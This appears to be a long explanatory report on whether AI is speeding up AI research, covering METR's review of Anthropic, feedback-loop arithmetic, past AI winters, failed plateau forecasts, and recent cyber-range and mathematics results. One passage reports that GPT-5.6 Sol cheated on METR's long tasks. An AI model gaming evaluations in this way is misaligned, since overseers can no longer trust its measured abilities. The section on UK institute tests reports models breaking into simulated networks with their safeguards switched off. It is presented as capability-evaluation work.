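*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work. That work adds to a company's total research effort, which also includes the compute for experiments. The effort then produces better methods, and so a more capable model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) describes disagreement among experts about where this leads. Some expect fully automated research and rapidly accelerating capabilities, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools.

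Ideas get harder to find, which slows the loop. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, research effort has to grow 1.5-fold per doubling to keep the pace steady. In the past, companies managed this by hiring people and buying chips. If they could do neither, the pace would hold only if each doubling made AI useful enough to raise total research effort 1.5-fold.

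AI-run research would also be limited by the compute available for experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a trial model. If AI agents prepare 100 experiments and the company has chips for ten, the extra work helps only by improving the choice of which ten to run. Davidson adds that some methods may show their value only at larger scales than anyone has yet used. A company whose training runs stopped growing would never discover those methods, however many AI researchers it had.

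Running AI systems as researchers also takes compute. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use each used $7,500 worth a day in mid-August 2026, double the level five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $1.9 million a year at list prices, or perhaps $190,000 if OpenAI's own costs are a tenth of that. Three more doublings would raise even the lower figure to $1.5 million. A chip shortage would therefore limit the supply of AI labour as well as the number of experiments.

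### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

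The public evidence is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
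| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

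METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

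Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

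METR found no bottleneck in compute or data holding back Anthropic's progress, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's compute was growing, and outsiders cannot examine the analysis to see how the finding would change if that growth slowed, which matters for any forecast of a stall. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant.

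Most, but not all, of METR's team supported the estimate of two, and they had seen evidence beyond the AECI scores. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. But the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it, according to Brinsa. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

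### Whether AI caused the speed-up

nostalgebraist, who found a single doubling of pace at each of OpenAI and Anthropic, suspects that Anthropic's is simply the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year late. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's doubling in 2024, because coding agents were too weak at the time. If AI research had since become a second source of acceleration, the frontier might now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is moving only about twice as fast.

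OpenAI's recent data also raise doubts. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI's research should be speeding up too, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has grown by about 900 percent since July. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off, as one would expect if compute were the limit. Researchers may also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, though gw attributes this to two years of accumulated human work.

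METR was better placed than outsiders to test nostalgebraist's explanation. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic showed METR metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with the training compute used in each. A sudden expansion of reasoning training should have been visible in those figures. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

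A jump combined with a smaller change of pace remains possible. dprkay redrew METR's chart that way and found that progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the new trend began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. dprkay tentatively thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double that rate only recently. The error bars are wide enough that chance could explain part of the pattern.

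Much of this disagreement disappears if the causes changed over time. Late reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it, which is close to METR's account. The 80 percent figure is still a subjective guess, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check it. Doubting it does not in itself make a stall more likely because, as Davidson points out, if AI labour did not cause the acceleration, ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than people had thought.

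### Why researchers would have to be much faster than progress

A company that doubles its overall progress through AI must be speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in three steps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply the whole speed-up. Let w be the share of earlier progress that came from efficiency. For overall progress to double, efficiency gains must come faster by a factor of

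m = (1 + w) / w

The value of m is 3 if efficiency used to supply half of progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates that m is 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

The next step goes from efficiency to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of research = √(labour × experimental compute)

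If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by between four and nine.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has made discoveries at double speed for several months has used up the easy ones sooner, and needs more labour to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that this would take perhaps ten times as much labour today, but stresses that the multiple could be substantially higher or lower. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for each other.

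In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This agrees with Cotra's result, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People also tend to judge AI by the tasks on which it saves the most time.

The result depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure with all developers included, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.32 times as fast. If half of earlier progress came from efficiency, m is 1.64, and the labour multiple before the last step is only 2.7. The result also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour had a weight of one-third and experiments two-thirds, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27. With the weights reversed, it would be about 3 to 5.

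The formula also assumes that labour can always replace experiments. If so, a company with half the experimental compute it had planned could make up the loss by doubling its researchers' labour. That may be realistic for a moderate shortage, since a careful researcher can learn more from each run. It can't hold for every shortage, because nobody can confirm that a method works at large scale without running it at that scale. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute is already the bottleneck, but doesn't rule out a bottleneck somewhat later.

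Code output is a rougher check. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers' effective output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

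### Whether the loop could sustain itself

In September, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued that AI self-improvement will not become a runaway process. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

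A simple model of the loop converts his estimate into a speedup. In this model, each unit of progress from other sources, such as more chips and staff, lets AI contribute another s units, which lead to s² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s). If s is 1 or more, the loop keeps going without outside help. If s has to rise 5-fold to 10-fold to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI makes overall progress 11 to 25 percent faster.

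METR's assessment, published six weeks later, implies a stronger loop. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure. In the simple loop, that corresponds to an s of about 0.4. Naam may therefore have underestimated the loop's strength, but he could still be right that it cannot sustain itself. His observation that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration now looks weaker, although progress that has nearly doubled in pace is not necessarily running away.

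Even a feedback loop too weak to cause runaway progress could offset much of a slowdown. While s stays below 1, AI multiplies the contribution of the other inputs. The table assumes that AI causes 80 percent of any speed-up and that s does not change when growth in the other inputs halves. The last column gives the resulting pace as a percentage of Anthropic's pace before October 2025.

| Overall speed-up today | Part due to AI | Pace if growth in other inputs halves |
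|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 62 percent |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 86 percent |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 130 percent |

Without AI's contribution, the last column would be 50 percent throughout, roughly what Whitfill and colleagues' model gives when compute growth halves. In the middle case, AI would offset most of the slowdown relative to earlier years, but progress would still be only half as fast as with AI and full compute growth. If the other inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually fade. These results are probably too favourable, because a chip shortage would also leave less compute to run AI researchers.

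The main reason to expect better is that s may rise as models improve. Lifland and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario, now forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of an AI speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. Either that model was seriously wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and their new forecasts mostly assume the model was wrong. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, who is more cautious, has become much more confident that AI will soon automate research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating without additional compute.

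### What models still do badly

Chan and Huamani report METR's finding that AI cannot yet do major work on its own in the most important stages of model training, although Anthropic researchers described early signs that this could change soon. For now, people decide what to investigate and AI speeds up the rest, so the work left to people will increasingly limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, and improving the AI's part further would not make it any faster.

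The fourth-quarter update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR shows gaps in what AI models can do. Models keep improving exponentially at work such as coding. But they failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning helps least with this kind of work, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, which gives a developer very few results to train on.

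The same features make progress harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the length of task models can complete doubled every four months on METR's earlier plot. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, and an evaluator whose longest tasks are eight times longer than today's models can complete would run out of hard ones in about a year. To replace them, the evaluator must time people on the new tasks, and timing an expert on a month-long task takes a month. Open-ended tasks also need skilled people to mark them.

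Weak judgement also holds back automated AI research, because a system that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones will waste scarce experiments. But a computer can check much of the work of training a frontier model, and AI can speed up the rest as long as a person corrects the result. METR's results on judgement are good evidence against full automation in late 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether people working with AI have doubled their pace.

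### Signs that the loop is fading or strengthening

The AECI would give the most direct evidence. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the best scores have been rising by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the gain over the next year fell back towards 15 points while researchers used more and more AI, the loop would be fading. Another gain of about 29 points would fit a one-time speed-up, whether from reasoning training or AI assistance. A gain well above 29 points would suggest the loop was strengthening, provided neither compute nor staff had grown faster than before.

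The number of experiments OpenAI runs per researcher could also help show whether AI-run research is offsetting slower growth in computing. If that number stays level while OpenAI's models improve faster, AI is probably helping researchers choose or design better experiments, but if progress slows, compute is the more likely limit. If developers with fewer chips catch up with the frontier while the gap in computing power widens, better methods would be replacing compute, though an evaluator would first have to exclude gains those developers made by training on a stronger model's outputs.

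Better judgement may be the earliest sign, because models need it before they can take over the parts of research that people still do. METR could repeat its request for new evaluations every few months. Once its staff begin to use some of the designs, models will have started to overcome one of the clearest remaining obstacles to automated research.

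## What the uneven history of AI says about lulls and jumps

AI research has stalled before. Its funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. The name dates from 1984, when Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, leading researchers who had lived through the first winter, warned at a conference that inflated expectations would bring another. The market for AI hardware collapsed three years later.

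### The winter of the 1970s

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Governments, which paid for most AI research, hoped for practical results such as automatic translation from Russian.

The programs worked on small demonstration problems but failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grew too fast for the computers of the time. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after five steps and a million billion after fifteen. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Neural networks also lost support after Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that the simplest ones could not learn some elementary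 patterns.

Government funders withdrew from AI research one after another. In 1966 a US advisory committee, ALPAC, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American agencies largely stopped paying for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers had promised, and British funding shrank to a few universities. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, moved money away from open-ended AI work after Congress had told the department to fund only research with a direct military use.

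This winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980, when it was ended by expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected by engineers from human specialists. The computer maker DEC began using one, XCON, in 1980 to choose the components for each customer's order, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the American and British governments responded with large programmes.

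### The winter of the late 1980s

The Fifth Generation project aimed to build machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason like people. American companies sold expert systems and expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

Expert systems also disappointed their owners. Every change in a company's products required new rules, which could conflict with thousands of old ones. The systems did not learn, and they made absurd mistakes on cases their designers had not foreseen. DARPA's new managers cut AI funding sharply in 1987, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

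Historians often date this winter from 1987 to about 1993, although many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for another decade. It ended through a combination of cheaper computers, data from the internet, and statistical methods that replaced handwritten rules. Investment on today's scale began only after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

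### Work that continued during the winters

Many of the methods that today's models depend on were developed during these lulls. Paul Werbos proposed training neural networks with backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting their weights, in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM spent the 1970s building speech recognition on statistics instead of grammar. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met DARPA's target of recognising about 1,000 words, but DARPA did not fund the planned follow-up.

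During the second AI winter, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1992), an early success for reinforcement learning, learned backgammon by playing against itself and approached the level of the best human players.

The US military also used AI in these years. In 1991 it planned transport for the Gulf War with a scheduling program called DART, which by DARPA's account repaid the agency's entire investment in AI over thirty years. The field's budgets and reputation did not reflect any of this work.

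### Which causes are present today

Predictions with specific dates are still common. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. The period has not ended. So far, models can solve mathematical problems that generations of experts could not, but their judgement in research is still weak. If the date passes without such a system, investors may react as governments did when Simon's predictions failed.

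The industry also depends on a few funders, as it did then, and they have far more at stake. DARPA could end a programme without hurting anyone outside the laboratories, whereas spending cuts by the four largest spenders would affect chipmakers, builders and lenders.

The technical causes of earlier AI winters are mostly absent today. AI programs in the 1970s failed outside demonstrations, whereas Anthropic's customers now pay at a rate of about $68 billion a year. Current models also learn from data, so developers do not have to write a rule for every case. A new winter would therefore probably begin with a loss of funding, and it would leave useful systems running. But expert systems also had paying customers, and the money they saved DEC did not prevent the crash of 1987.

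### The wall reports of late 2024

The first recent test of a plateau prediction came in November 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Leaks described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and prominent sceptics concluded that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was reaching its limits.

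*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, argued that pretraining was only one stage of development, citing gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1. It also forecast that the change of method would make the pace of progress harder to predict and widen the gaps between companies.

Sutskever was right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, where loss barely fell until early 2026. The sceptics were wrong to extend his point to AI as a whole. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that its benchmark results were well beyond what people had anticipated, but that the version OpenAI eventually released was underwhelming by comparison. Even so, the released version had a 50 percent time horizon of 92 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for GPT-4o, which was released eleven months earlier.

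### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many commentators took its modest improvement over o3 as a sign that progress was stalling. Wildeford called it "a small step for intelligence" but a giant leap for ordinary people, most of whom had never used a reasoning model.

METR's measurements did not show a stall. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 92 minutes for o3 less than four months before. That is a doubling about every 197 days, slightly faster than the long-run average of about 210. GPT-5 looked disappointing largely because its name led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and was far better, whereas OpenAI released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

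People who had expected much faster progress were wrong too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then. He estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, about 50 percent faster than its historical rate. But he had seen no very large jumps, and he concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. METR (2026) later described growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend, which shows how hard it is to detect even a 50 percent change in pace within a year.

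The frontier moved quickly after that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about twelve in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but its central value is more than five times GPT-5's and came six months after commentators had diagnosed a stall.

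### Why an exponential and an S-curve look alike

No exponential trend can last forever. Many turn out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The standard example is logistic growth, whose equation appears in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

- A is the quantity that grows, here capability.
- k is its initial growth rate.
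- K is the ceiling at which it levels off.

While A is small compared with the ceiling K, the second term is close to zero, so growth is nearly exponential. The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 10 percent below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 percent below at half.

METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two, so a single measurement cannot distinguish exponential growth from an S-curve until the horizon has reached about half its ceiling, when at most one doubling remains. Measuring a series of models gives a better test but takes time. On an S-curve, a horizon that initially doubled every four months would take about 13 months to climb from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

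Knowing that growth has a ceiling is also not enough to know how high the ceiling is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if growth levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a curve that ignores the ceiling may fit across a very large range of capabilities.

### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

The most careful statistical case for a coming plateau is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). The paper fits a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

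That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10 percent miss counts equally for every model. The S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, a 10 percent miss on a three-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as the same miss on a three-minute one, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

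Their second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for a plateau. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each following an S-curve. The base model's curve began to flatten in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. Growth stops when no new technology arrives. This model's forecasts were similar to METR's until about July 2026 and diverged after that.

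The single S-curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the bend, so a bend in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons between 1.5 and 2 hours, implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at about five hours, although Ge and colleagues' data did not include it. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in its list of premature S-curve predictions, ahead of official forecasts that kept expecting growth in solar power to level off.

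The two-part model has lasted a little longer, but METR's November 2026 update still found exponential gains on work that a computer can check. OpenAI's pretraining had also sped up by then, more than a year after the base model was supposed to have passed its bend. Ge and colleagues allowed for new breakthroughs and called continued exponential growth plausible, so these results weaken their forecast more than their explanation of how progress works. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but its abstract repeats that the aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

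### What could reveal a bend

Time horizons are now a poor way to detect a plateau. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower estimate was no better than Opus 4.6's four months earlier, while the higher one was more than twenty times as long. METR considered the higher estimate outside the range in which its test was reliable.

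The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error of plausible size would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR may have recruited stronger engineers for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and would distort the doubling time as well.

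The same proportional gain in time horizon can reflect different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The frontier horizon had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and kept doubling at least as fast, which suggests that the underlying ability was growing faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in horizons.

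*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared steady, accelerating and saturating growth in ability. It found that the data could not settle which was correct, and that the choice depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

Astral Codex Ten proposes a default for people with no theory of what drives progress. If all they know about a trend is that it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). Dating the trend from 2019 gave a 22 percent chance that it would end within two years. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, the same formula now gives about 47 percent. The rule still supports the weaker conclusion that anyone who expects the trend to bend this year in particular needs some evidence about the cause.

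### Counting the misses on both sides

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Late 2024 | OpenAI's pretraining was nearly flat until early 2026, but overall capability rose quickly |
| Progress is stalling after GPT-5 | August 2025 | The time horizon was more than five times as long by February 2026 |
| METR's trend passed its bend in June 2025 | February 2026 | The next results were above the implied ceiling |
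| An eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible | Early 2025 | The frontier passed eight hours about six months late |
| *AI 2027*: 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software problems, by the end of August 2025 | April 2025 | The best score was about 75 percent |
| A 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 (Cotra's median) | January 2026 | Cotra considered it much too low within two months |
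| A seven-minute horizon without written reasoning by 2028 | 2026, on data up to April | GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the source of the last row, tested how well models solve problems without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers had not expected a 30-minute time horizon until the end of the decade.

All three plateau predictions failed as forecasts of overall progress, and so did two forecasts of very rapid progress. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, *AI 2027* also made a faster-than-trend forecast that the 80 percent time horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. The two forecasts based on recent trends, Cotra's and the one for unwritten reasoning, were too slow. These seven forecasts are ones people happened to write about, not a random sample, so the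 count can't be used to estimate a probability for the next one, but it suggests that experts err in both directions and by large margins.

### How steady gains produce sudden results

Forecasts also fail because many tasks are all or nothing. A proof with one gap is invalid, and a program that is almost correct may not run. A model can improve at such a task for years while its score stays at zero.

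The effect is stronger on tasks with many steps, because errors compound, as in LeCun's formula. If a model cannot correct its mistakes, most of its improvement on a task of 50 independent steps comes from small gains in per-step accuracy near 100%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 8 percent |
| 98 percent | 36 percent |
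| 99 percent | 61 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

New methods can also produce jumps. Reinforcement learning, for example, made models more reliable at many kinds of task at about the same time.

Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In the paper's examples, which included three-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose steeply.

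Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases showed up under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When the three gave partial credit for each correct digit, the same models improved smoothly. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsher score.

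Both papers are useful to forecasters. Scoring with partial credit can reveal progress before a jump, which makes the jump less mysterious. But a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails completely, and in such cases the sudden change is what matters.

Later work tried to predict the all-or-nothing scores. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. On another task, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a task to find out where ordinary models would begin to succeed, and could predict this for models using about four times as much compute. These methods work when the forecaster already has the right test and weaker models sometimes pass it. They offer little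 help with a task that no current model has completed, or one that nobody has thought to test.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed a much harder range eight months later. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

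| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

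The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same test, so these conditions do not explain the difference between the models.

The underlying ability may have changed only modestly. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of, say, ten runs, its true rate could have been as high as 26 percent. On a task with 50 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 97.3 to 99.5 percent would raise the success rate from about 26 to 76 percent. A record of how far each failed attempt got would have given more warning than the count of successes.

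### The open problems of mathematics

In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), this shocked mathematicians but did not convince them that AI would matter in research, since Olympiad problems have known answers. A year later, Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial equations open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists more results from the following two weeks, including a refutation of a 153-year-old conjecture by Maxwell and ten advances that an internal OpenAI model made with about $2,000 worth of computing.

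djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

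AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 300 of them in six months. The actual rate for djbinder's top 100 was roughly 90 times as high, though the two lists contain different problems and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own list.

Running a model repeatedly is cheap, which helped turn a gradual gain into a sudden one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model 4,000 problems and in October released results on 372 of them. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent, and 42 percent came with a complete proof that a computer could check. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

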